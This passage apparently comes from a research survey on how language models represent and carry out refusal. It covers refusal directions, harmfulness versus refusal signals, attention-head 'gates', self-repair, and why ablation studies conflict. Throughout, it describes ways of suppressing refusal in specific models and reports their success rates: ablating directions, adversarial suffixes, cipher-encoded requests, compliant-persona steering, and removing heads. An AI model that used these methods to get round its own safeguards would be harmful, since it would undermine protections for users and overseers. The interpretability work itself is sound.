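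They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Even under this standard, they found several directions that affected refusal far more than random ones did, though each new direction was generally weaker than the ones before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together kept increasing the number of harmful answers, and removing four or more produced more harmful answers than removing the average-based direction. Removing several average-based directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is the best evidence in the study that the independent directions contribute to refusal in different ways.

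It is less clear how much the model uses these directions in normal operation. The researchers showed that text can suppress at least one of them. Adversarial suffixes that did so got harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But the researchers optimized those suffixes to produce compliance as well as to suppress the direction, so the 36% can't all be attributed to suppressing the direction. They also optimized every direction toward the same target replies, which they generated with the help of the original average-based direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

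### Recognizing harm and declining to answer

None of these independent directions has an obvious meaning. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates two signals that are easy to interpret, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model is about to refuse it.

Harmfulness and refusal go together for most prompts, so the researchers concentrated on the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing markers. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that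 the model answered. Within a few tokens, the activations went from grouping by whether the request was harmful to grouping by whether the model refused it.

The difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, measured at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't show that they have different functions. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Judging a request harmful then leads to a word of agreement instead of a negative one.

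An answer of "Certainly" meant that the request was harmful. The model answered "No" when asked about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. The model answered "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No". If the refusal direction carried a judgment of harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

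When a reader objected that "No" is an answer here and not a refusal, Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce whichever words express refusal in context. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer, as opposed to producing the words for it.

They also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. A detector built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier, caught 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its reply.

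How separate the harmfulness and refusal directions look depends on where one measures them. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the two in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Their similarity was 0.16 when the harmfulness direction was taken from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from further along. It was 0.977 when both were taken from the end of the instruction, but that comparison was nearly circular because the prompts used to define the two directions overlapped so much there. Within the model's written reasoning, the similarity was 0.49.

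The two signals also seem to form at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson tracked three directions that distinguish moral from neutral text in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training checkpoints. These directions were essentially complete by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees without rebuilding them. By contrast, the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, about twice the value for a matched random comparison. The base model therefore had a faint precursor, and post-training built most of the rest.

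Refusal is easier to separate from moral judgment in some models than in others. Removing the refusal direction in OLMo-3 hardly affected its accuracy on moral judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it cut accuracy from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to refusal drawing on broad moral content in Llama but mainly on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo-3.

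### Eleven kinds of refusal

Most of these experiments use dangerous requests, but models also decline questions that are missing information, ask for something the model can't do, or assume the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusal directions for eleven categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, two concern the model's limitations, two cover unclear or unanswerable requests, and one covers harmless prompts that look dangerous.

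In Gemma, refusal directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.96 or more. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for categories about ability or missing information.

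Yet steering with nearly any of these directions had the same effect on the refusal rate, and none made the model refuse more selectively. The researchers used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. In Gemma, all eleven directions raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% on the prompts it should refuse, and to between 93% and 100% on those it should answer.

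The near-identical endpoints are weaker evidence than they look, because two models that refuse almost everything have little room to differ. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen at about 50% on both measures, roughly where it started. At lower steering strengths, refusal and over-refusal rose together, though the directions for ability and missing information took effect more gradually than the safety ones.

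The wording of the refusals differed more. When Gemma was steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of its sampled refusals cited its limitations as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% expressed confusion. Most of the safety directions produced objections about harm or illegality. The wording matched the direction less consistently in the other two models, Llama and Qwen, where the direction about personhood most often produced a safety objection.

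To explain how different directions can have such similar effects, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature is easier to interpret than a neuron. Some refusal-related features appeared across all the categories and responded to things like prohibited content. Many others appeared in only one or a few categories and corresponded to particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers or brief statements of confusion.

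A simplified version of this account shows why adding a direction and removing it give different impressions. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part s and a specific part t, with all the parts equal in length and at right angles. Any two directions then have a similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding either one moves the activations the same distance along s. If s determines whether the model refuses and t affects only how it refuses, adding any of the directions will have the same effect on whether the model refuses.

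Now take a refused prompt from category 2, with activation s + t₂, and remove the direction for category 1, s + t₁. The result is:

½s − ½t₁ + t₂

Half the shared signal is still there, which may be enough for a refusal. But the average of all eleven directions is s + (t₁ + … + t₁₁)/11, and removing that from the same activation leaves:

t₂ − (t₁ + … + t₁₁)/11

The shared part is completely gone. The study's results fit this pattern fairly well. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while removing a direction computed from all eleven categories stopped 81%. Removing the all-category direction stopped 70% of refusals in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Removing a single-category direction stopped fewer in both models, although one of Qwen's reached 74%.

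### The compact view's reply

A defender of the compact view can accept most of this. If one direction computed from a broad mixture of prompts removes 70% to 87% of refusals of eleven different kinds, the single direction works on a harder test than the one Arditi and colleagues used. Even a five-dimensional cone takes up a tiny part of a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. The refusal signal also stays much the same across categories while judgments of harm vary, as one would expect if safety training added a small link between recognizing harm and refusing.

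That reply counts against the claim that refusal is spread widely through the activations, but it doesn't show that refusal is one-dimensional. Between 13% and 30% of refusals remained after the mixed direction was removed, and Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions were more effective together than individually. The geometry is best described as a dominant shared direction with several weaker ones around it.

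How dominant it is may depend on something as mundane as the first word of the refusals in the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2 1B, using a measure called stable rank. The stable rank of a set of vectors is 1 if they all lie along one line, and higher if they spread out over several directions. For the first tokens that the training data tells the model to produce, it has a simple formula:

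stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 5 if five openings are equally common. Training on a repeated opening pushes the model's activations in nearly the same direction for every harmful prompt, so a shared refusal direction is a natural result. When Labunets fine-tuned the model on more varied openings, the changes in its activations tended to spread over more directions, and removing a single direction became less effective. The study covers one small model and uses some synthetic training data, and the predicted refusal directions only partly matched the actual ones. It still suggests that compact refusal results partly from how developers write refusals and is not a necessary feature of language models.

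### Different parts with the same effect

Redundancy concerns the components that produce refusal more than the directions that represent it. In OLMo-3, removing one direction cut the refusal rate on Reblitz-Richardson's test prompts from 25% to zero, but the signal along that direction came from many attention heads. Reblitz-Richardson measured how specifically each head contributed to the signal. The top head accounted for about 12% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs also supplied 38% of what the model wrote at the position that determines whether it refuses.

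If a signal has that many contributors, many interchangeable sets of parts may be able to produce it. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) looked for such sets by deleting rows of a model's weight matrices to make it refuse more. Each row holds the weights that produce one output number. The researchers used two attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to an outcome, to find rows that favored complying with harmful requests, and then set those rows to zero.

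The methods chose largely different rows. Rows on both lists made up only 3% to 6% of the rows on either, across four models and five kinds of harm. Both sets nevertheless produced refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, either one raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests to at least 82%, while refusal of matched harmless requests stayed at 8% or below. To check that the particular rows mattered, the researchers also deleted random rows, taking the same number from each layer. They ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B with one of the two methods:

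| Kind of request | Share of rows deleted | Refusal rate, chosen rows | Refusal rate, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The medical and legal results deserve less weight, because deleting a tenth of the rows reduced the model's score on grade-school mathematics to about zero. The smaller edits for hate and crime still lowered that score by 22 to 34 percentage points, and over-refusal on a harder set of harmless prompts rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

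Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace" and say that they tested sufficiency, not necessity. Their result shows that there are many ways to push a model toward refusing, but not that the original model has many refusal mechanisms, since the deleted rows had been promoting compliance. They connect their finding to Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions, but it doesn't settle the number of dimensions, because two separate sets of rows could just as well shift the activations along the same line.

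A part that starts working when another part fails would be better evidence of redundancy. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report something like this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders to look for sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Removing the sets they found produced harmful answers to about 33% of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing equal numbers of random active features did so for five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

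On these lists, 1,656 of 2,538 features in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. Leaving the inactive features out of the removal cut the number of harmful answers from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama, even though removing a feature that is already at zero should change nothing. The researchers attribute this to self-repair. They argue that removing the active features switches on the inactive ones, which then help restore the refusal. They call these "hydra" features, after the monster that grew new heads.

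When they removed only the active features, 74% of the silent features in Llama became active. Nearly all of these did so at the marker that opens the text. That is an odd place for a backup refusal mechanism, because the marker comes before the user's request and activity there can't reflect what the user asked. The features may be reacting to the removal itself and influencing the reply from that position. Forcing them to high values made Gemma call meditation potentially harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it, while Llama inserted stray "no"s into its answer. These effects show that the features are more than noise, but not that they form a second system for detecting harm. Sparse autoencoders are also unstable. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

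Whole layers can look redundant as well. A small replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful prompts. Subtracting the most effective layer's direction from every layer stopped 97% of refusals. Subtracting each layer's own direction from that layer also stopped 97%, and doing the same but skipping the most effective layer stopped 98%. Intervening at the most effective layer was therefore unnecessary. But the next layer's subtraction could remove whatever signal the skipped layer passed on, so the result is only weak evidence that other layers would compensate if that one stopped working.

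There is a more direct null result for attention heads. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 top-ranked heads from each of three models and turned at most one refusal per model into an answer. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, had disrupted most of a model's refusals through a single head.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have another source of redundancy, because the decision to refuse can be held in the text they have already written as well as in their activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tests this on 100 harmful instructions that such models normally refuse. Steering the activations toward compliance worked less well when the model kept its original reasoning than when it could rewrite that reasoning under steering. The rewritten reasoning also influenced the answer when given to an unsteered model. Reblitz-Richardson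 found that altering GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning made it refuse all seven harmless requests in one test and answer six of ten harmful requests that it had consistently refused. A search limited to heads, neurons or directions would therefore miss part of what keeps a refusal in place in these models.

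## The case for a small trigger and a distributed response

The experiments described so far seem to contradict one another. Refusal depended on a single attention head in one study but persisted in another after twenty were disabled. An intermediate view explains such conflicts by dividing refusal into stages in which the model detects harm, selects refusal as its response, and generates the text. If a few components start this sequence and many carry it out, how localized refusal looks will depend on which stage an experiment disrupts.

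### Detecting, deciding and writing

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) describes a rough version of this sequence. The model computes whether to refuse in its early and middle layers, then writes the result along the refusal direction. Attention heads spread this signal across many token positions, and later layers turn it into words.

To study the first stage, they calculated which changes to Gemma-2-2B's early activations would most increase the later signal along the refusal direction. One prompt asked for a strategy for hugging someone, which the model normally provides. The most influential sparse autoencoder feature represented sexual content, and when it was added, the model responded by refusing to produce sexually explicit material. For a question about testing a new bacterium, adding a feature for infectious disease produced a refusal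 that mentioned dangerous pathogens. Several detectors therefore seem to feed the same refusal signal, though the study used only three handwritten prompts and one arbitrarily chosen early layer.

In work published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers found a similar sequence when a model refused a request that spelled out "bomb" letter by letter. Features for bombs and weapons activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which then promoted "I", the first word of the refusal.

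However, models that detect the same sensitive topic can respond to it differently. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) cites a companion study in which four models answered questions about Chinese politics. A simple classifier could detect political sensitivity from each model's activations with 94% to 99% accuracy. Yet Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time.

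### A gate and its amplifiers

Frank looked for the components that connect detection to refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The main tests used 120 pairs of prompts with the same structure, one sensitive and one not. One pair for Qwen3-8B was a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the same question about the Berlin Wall.

Frank combined four methods. Output attribution measures how much each head's own contribution favors refusal words over the first word of an ordinary answer. Directional intervention takes one head at a time and weakens a direction associated with sensitive content. Activation interchange copies a head's activations from one prompt of a pair into the other. Knockout removes one head to test whether heads in later layers then contribute less to refusal.

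The interchange test needs a measure of how far the model has moved away from answering. Frank took the start of the model's answer to the control prompt and calculated ℓ, the average negative log-probability of its tokens, after each prompt. A higher ℓ means that the model finds the answer less likely. The gap G is ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control), and each head gets two scores:

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's control activations)] / G

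sufficiency = [ℓ(control, with the head's sensitive activations) − ℓ(control)] / G

Suppose ℓ is 3.0 after the sensitive prompt and 1.0 after the control, so the gap is 2.0. If swapping one head lowers ℓ from 3.0 to 2.9, that head's necessity is 0.1/2.0, or 5%.

In each model, Frank identified one head in an intermediate layer as a likely "gate", which helps start refusal. Later "amplifier" heads strengthen the refusal signal but don't start it on their own.

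| Model | Gate's necessity | Gate's sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In Qwen3-8B, the gate attends to the politically sensitive word, or to punctuation if there is no such word. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting tokens. This is consistent with the gate detecting the content and the amplifiers responding to the gate's output.

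Output attribution alone would have missed Qwen3-8B's gate, which ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads and accounted for less than 1% of the total. This is because output attribution counts only what a head directly contributes toward refusal words. Suppose a gate contributes 1 unit directly and ten later heads contribute 10 units each, with 2 of each head's 10 units depending on the gate. The gate's direct share is 1 of 101 units, about 1%, but removing it lowers the total by 21 units.

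A small direct share doesn't set the gate apart, though, because the amplifiers Frank tested also contributed less than 1% each. The knockout is better evidence. In a check on 20 pairs, removing Qwen3-8B's gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for removing random heads at similar depths and 7.7% for the most disruptive of those. But the later heads depend only partly on the gate. In each of the three models, one later head contributed more after the knockout, and in Phi-4-mini it was the top amplifier. Self-repair could explain these increases.

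The interchange scores have another weakness, because part of the gap probably reflects the change of topic. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square even if the model has no tendency to refuse. A head that only carries the topic forward could therefore score above zero on both measures. Qwen3-8B also answered most of the political questions. An automated check counted nine refusals in 120, eight of them about Tiananmen Square, and two human raters counted 22 and 44. For this model, the experiment measures how political content changes an answer as much as it measures refusal.

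### What happened to the written answers

Removing the gate had almost no effect on what the models wrote. In a first test, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after Frank removed the gate. Refusals fell to 18 only after Frank intervened on 26 heads across several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the groups of heads lowered refusals from 30 to 29.

Frank then had human raters label a larger set of Phi-4-mini's replies without knowing which intervention had produced them:

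| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Removing ten well-chosen heads spread across the network reduced refusals far more than removing any group within one layer, and more than removing a larger mixed group. This is the study's best behavioral evidence for a distributed response. However, the study did not test removing ten random heads, and the raters judged only whether a reply was a refusal, so some of the lost refusals may have become useless replies.

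A different test suggests that Phi-4-mini's gate can help trigger a refusal even though the model can refuse without it. When Frank wrote harmful requests in a simple cipher, the model treated them as puzzles and refused none of 120. Copying in the gate's activation from the plain version of each request produced 58 refusals, according to an automated check that no human verified. The same test on Qwen3-8B's political questions produced no refusals, but that model had refused few of those questions in plain text.

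The same pattern had appeared in early experiments on Llama-2 7B. Arditi reported that the refusal heads found there were enough to induce refusal, but that the model still refused strongly when those heads were removed or their activations were replaced with those from a harmless prompt. Other parts of the model therefore seem able to produce refusal without these heads.

### From detection heads to refusal heads

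*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) tested the link between detection and refusal in six models, using groups of attention heads. It compared prompts that differed in one word, such as "bomb" versus "model". It defined detection heads as those whose attention from the end of the prompt shifted most toward the harmful word, and refusal heads as those that wrote most strongly along a refusal direction while the model was replying. It also identified "safety neurons", MLP neurons that write along the same direction.

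The detection heads responded to more than alarming words or the difficulty of a prompt. In the three models where Chu and colleagues checked, the heads' signal was roughly three to four times as strong on harmful prompts as on harmless prompts designed to look harmful. It was weakest on hard mathematics problems.

Removing detection heads or safety neurons weakened the refusal heads' contribution, while removing random components barely affected it. To rule out a common cause acting on both groups, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' output between paired prompts. They then measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution this explained:

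| Model | Harmless signal into harmful prompt | Harmful signal into harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

These effects are substantial in five of the six models, and are much better evidence of a connection than a 1% change from a single head. In every model, adding the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it, as one would expect if several routes can activate the refusal heads. Frank's scores for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B show the reverse, with necessity above sufficiency, but they measure the probability of an answer, not the activity of refusal heads.

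The swap shows that detection heads influence refusal heads, but not whether the model would have written a different answer. A separate test of written replies is hard to reconcile with a simple chain from detection to refusal. When Chu and colleagues removed the top 1% of safety components, Llama-3's rate of safe replies to prompts with adversarial suffixes fell from 75% to 2%, while Llama-2's fell only from 54% to 40%. Llama-3's safety depended heavily on these components, even though it had the weakest measured link between detection and refusal. Its refusal components may receive their signal by another route. The suffixes had already weakened refusal, so this test can't establish that the same removal would stop the models from refusing ordinary harmful requests.

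### Detecting harm early and writing the refusal late

Multilingual models offer another way to separate the stages, because a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in another language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studies this in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Each layer in such a model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

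The model still detected harm when it failed to refuse. In a middle layer, the directions separating harmful from harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. The difference between refused and answered prompts was nearly perpendicular to this harm direction and grew much larger in the late layers. Experts associated with harm also overlapped considerably across languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all by the final layer. The researchers propose this as a reason refusal can fail in one language while detection still works, though they did not test it by altering the experts.

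Kompella and Mahajan then tested how the harm signal leads to a refusal. Adding the harm direction once, in a middle layer, briefly made refusal words more likely, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it at every generated token turned 65% of harmful answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction, and made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. The decision therefore seems to build up as the model writes, at least in a model that reasons before answering.

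Late in the network, the MLPs pushed toward refusal while attention in the same layer pushed against it. Halving that attention block's output restored refusal on 54% of the harmful prompts that the model had previously answered, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 9%. Editing only the heads that seemed responsible had no effect, although many of those replies ended before the model reached a decision. The late stage was thus localized to a layer but apparently not to a few heads. Kompella and Mahajan found a similar opposition in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second mixture-of-experts model. That model doesn't write out its reasoning, so they couldn't use it to confirm the finding that refusal builds up during generation.

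Other reasoning models can lose a refusal after apparently reaching it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* used a classifier to estimate, at each point in a model's reasoning about a harmful request, whether the model would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end the reasoning. The heads that suppress refusal, described earlier, push the estimate down at this point. The classifier learned from the final position of each example, so its scores in the middle of the reasoning may not measure quite the same thing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the written reasoning can also contain a small trigger. In models trained on another model's reasoning, subtle differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could fully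 determine whether the model refused.

### A persona that blocks refusal

A model's apparent personality can also interfere with a refusal the model has begun to form. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to answer everything fully with instructions to be evasive. Adding it at a late layer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

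Subtracting the persona direction at the same layer brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 1.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal, not whether it computes one. But the result is partly built into the test. Subtracting the persona direction at the layer where they added it undoes the intervention, while subtracting it at an earlier layer can't, because the persona isn't there yet.

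Their tests at later layers are more informative. Subtracting the persona two layers after adding it restored refusals to 85.9%, but subtracting it four layers after restored them to only 49.8%, evidently because other components had already responded to it. Adding the refusal direction before the persona didn't help, leaving refusals at 2.6%, so the persona can override a refusal signal that is already present. Adding the direction at two later layers raised refusals to 65.5%.

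This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that Llama-3.1-8B commits to refusing relatively early. Swapping in activations from a less harmful request reliably weakened Llama's refusal signal in earlier layers, but no longer did so reliably at a layer before the one where Zhong and Li added the persona. OLMo-3's signal was still reversible at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal. If Llama has already committed to refusing before the layer where the persona is added, the persona result shows that a later intervention can still change the answer.

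Llama often stopped refusing without giving a harmful answer. With the persona added, 42% of its replies were harmful and 56% were neither refusals nor harmful. The persona direction also points slightly against the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama, so adding enough of it could directly cancel some of the refusal signal. The result also depends on what "persona" means. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a direction based on roleplay and found a similarity of +0.65 with refusal in the same model. Zhong and Li's finding is about one compliant persona that they added artificially, and they don't claim to have found the full circuit behind it.

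### Whether these parts form a circuit

In interpretability, a circuit is a set of components and connections that together account for a behavior. The evidence for the gate and the detection heads supports a weaker claim, that one component influences another. For Qwen3-8B's gate, the combined necessity and sufficiency score was higher than any produced by 10,000 random reassignments of the signs in the data, so the effect is unlikely to be noise.

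The effect is reliable but small, and a necessity of 1.1% leaves almost 99% of the gap unexplained. The low score could reflect redundancy or a minor role. Phi-4-mini's results favor redundancy, because removing ten heads together stopped most refusals, while removing one stopped almost none.

The internal measurements are also a poor substitute for reading the answers. Frank compared refusal with the change in a signal for sensitive content across 96 of Phi-4-mini's replies. The correlation was 0.43 overall but −0.09 after accounting for which heads had been removed. The signal differed between strong and weak interventions but showed no sign of predicting which prompts the model would refuse under a given intervention. The −0.09 estimate is imprecise because the model still refused nearly every prompt under most of the interventions.

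Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct push toward refusal for Qwen3-8B on varied political questions and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. Frank did not break that contribution down further. An account based only on gates and amplifiers would miss the MLPs that Nguyen and colleagues found to matter most after some kinds of training.

"Circuit" is therefore a reasonable name for a partial pathway, in which some components detect harmful content and influence others that help produce a refusal, but the word is too strong if it implies a complete list of the parts that make a model refuse. Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads with necessity scores of 1.0% to 4.7%, but did not test whether later heads depended on them. In each of four pairs of smaller and larger models from the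 same family, the strongest directional effect of any single head was weaker in the larger model, by a factor of 1.3 to more than 50.

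## Why ablation studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues got Llama-2-7b-chat to answer most harmful requests by disabling one attention head, but when Srivastava and Panda removed twenty heads from each of three other models, each model lost at most one refusal. Both teams call the heads they removed safety heads, but they chose and disabled them differently, counted refusals differently and studied different models. Any of these differences could affect the result, and some matter much more than others.

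### How researchers choose the heads

Zhou and colleagues scored heads by the effect of disabling them, whereas Srivastava and Panda scored them by how much of their attention went to the system prompt while the model wrote its reply. Heads that attend closely to the system prompt may help the model follow the developer's instructions, but a model can also refuse because of what the user's request says, and removing those heads would not prevent that. The twenty-head result is therefore good evidence that the model can still refuse without the heads that attend most to the system prompt, but much weaker evidence that refusal doesn't depend on any small group of heads.

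Other studies score heads in other ways. *When Thinking Backfires* picked heads that attend strongly to the empty space where a model's reasoning would normally go. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* applied its refusal classifier to each head's output separately. The heads that attend to a particular place, the heads that write a refusal signal and the heads whose removal changes the answer need not be the same.

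Changing the score used to choose which weights to delete can even reverse the result. Eswar and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more by deleting the weight rows that their attribution methods picked. When they instead deleted rows with high average activation, refusal of hateful requests fell from 49% to 12%. In a separate test on ordinary text, average activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, so a score can be repeatable and still pick the wrong parts of the model.

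### What takes the place of a removed part

Ablation results disagree even within Zhou and colleagues' paper. The table shows the average rise in attack success on one set of harmful prompts when they disabled between one and five heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, using each of their two methods.

| How they chose the heads | Attention flattened | Output shrunk almost to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole set of prompts | +0.68 | +0.02 |
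| Separately for each prompt | +0.46 | +0.22 |

Shrinking the heads' output had almost no effect when the heads were chosen once for the whole set. Srivastava and Panda found something similar when they set heads' outputs to zero. The conflict between the two papers may therefore have little to do with the models, though the comparison is imperfect because the two methods picked largely different heads.

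Shrinking heads worked better when they were chosen for each prompt, though mainly when several were shrunk at once. On a second set of prompts, disabling one such head raised attack success by 0.03 and disabling three raised it by 0.41, a pattern that redundancy among the heads would produce.

What zeroing does depends on the values a component normally takes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every replacement value on a single scale. They take two prompts that differ in one respect and record a component's activation on each. Let a be its value on the prompt under study and m the midpoint between the two values. Replacing a with some value v then gives a dose of

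λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the component its value on the partner prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues worked with true and false statements, but the same arithmetic applies to refusal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a harmful prompt and 2 on a matching safe one, so the midpoint m is 4. Substituting the safe value gives (2 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −1. Substituting zero gives (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, which overshoots the safe value. Another neuron might have an activation of 2 on the harmful prompt and 6 on the safe one. Substituting the safe value again gives −1, but substituting zero gives (0 − 4)/(2 − 4) = +2, which doubles the harmful signal that the researcher meant to delete.

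The dose also becomes very large when the two prompts barely differ. For example, zeroing a neuron that is at 7 on one prompt and 6 on the other gives a dose of −13. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over a balanced set of prompts gives a dose near 0 overall, but not for every pair. Srivastava and Panda used only zeroing and left averages to future work, so we cannot tell whether their intervention was mild, extreme or partly in the wrong direction.

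### Self-repair

Srivastava and Panda explain their result by proposing that when a safety head is removed, the rest of the network compensates, carrying enough of the signal for the model to keep refusing. They did not measure this. Refusals disappeared equally rarely whether they removed five heads or twenty. One would expect that if the network compensated, but also if the removed heads had little to do with refusal.

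Language models can compensate for the loss of a layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each attention layer directly raised the score of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. Without compensation, the score should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less.

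In the examples McGrath and colleagues traced, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally suppress the top answer also did so less strongly. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the output keeps when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

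Some of this repair comes from rescaling and involves no reaction by any other head or neuron. Before a transformer converts its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new score is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling accounts for 0.19 of apparent repair.

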